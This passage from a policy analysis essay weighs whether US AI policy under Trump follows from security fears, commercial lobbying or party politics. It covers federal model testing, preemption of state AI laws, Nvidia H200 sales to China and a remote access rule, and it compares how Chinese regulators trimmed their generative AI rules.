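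Trump's turn towards testing mostly reflects a perceived threat. He had scrapped Biden's testing rules, but reversed course within weeks of a model that frightened banks and security officials, though his view of China had not softened. Companies still influenced how far he went. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that Trump reportedly delayed the order after calls from Sacks and technology executives. Trump publicly cited the US lead over China as his reason, and the calls may have persuaded him of it.

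Just Security also explains the voluntary framework as a bargain that gives both the industry and the White House more power. Companies help design the rules that apply to them, and the president gains influence over their releases without asking Congress. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. The government wanted to see the models because of concern about cyberattacks, but that concern doesn't explain why the rules had to stay so vague.

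Preemption owes more to commercial interest and party politics than to rivalry with China. OpenAI and Google had asked for relief from state laws as part of the industry's wider lobbying, and both would want it even if China had no AI industry. In his December 2025 order, Trump also complained that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers, a concern unrelated to any foreign rival. Platformer cites an Axios report that, around the time Mythos appeared, Trump officials were pressing Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon AI safety bills. The administration wanted more federal testing and less state testing, so it was apparently concerned with who would control the rules as well as with their cost.

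The exceptions in the December order support this reading. Trump told his advisers not to propose overriding state laws on child safety or, for the most part, on data centres. A state that blocks data centres could slow American AI far more than one that asks developers for a safety report, so someone who cared only about the race would have overridden the data centre laws first. Trump more likely exempted them because the public is angry about data centres.

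The decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China is harder to classify. Under Sacks's theory of dependence, the sales serve a security purpose. But when Trump announced the decision in December 2025, he said the government would receive 25 percent of the proceeds, which does nothing to make China more dependent. Meeks accused the administration of using export controls as "a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations". A government that believed in the theory would track whether Chinese developers were buying fewer Chinese chips, and stop the sales if they were not.

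The remote access rule looks more like a response to a threat. It closes a gap that Chinese developers were using, and it costs American chipmakers and their data centre customers money. It also took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. If Trump saw chips only as something to trade, he might have delayed the rule as a concession to Xi. He may still have wanted it as leverage for later talks, and an offer to relax it in return for lower tariffs or larger purchases of American crops would suggest that he did.

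Chinese regulators also have mixed motives. Abiri describes how, in July 2023, they dropped a plan to license every generative AI service in advance and a demand for accuracy that companies could not have met. Both changes helped Chinese developers compete. But the regulators kept the security assessments and the requirement to uphold "core socialist values", although such checks had delayed ERNIE Bot by months. Beijing seems to have dropped rules that slowed its companies because of competition with the United States, but kept those that protected the Party.
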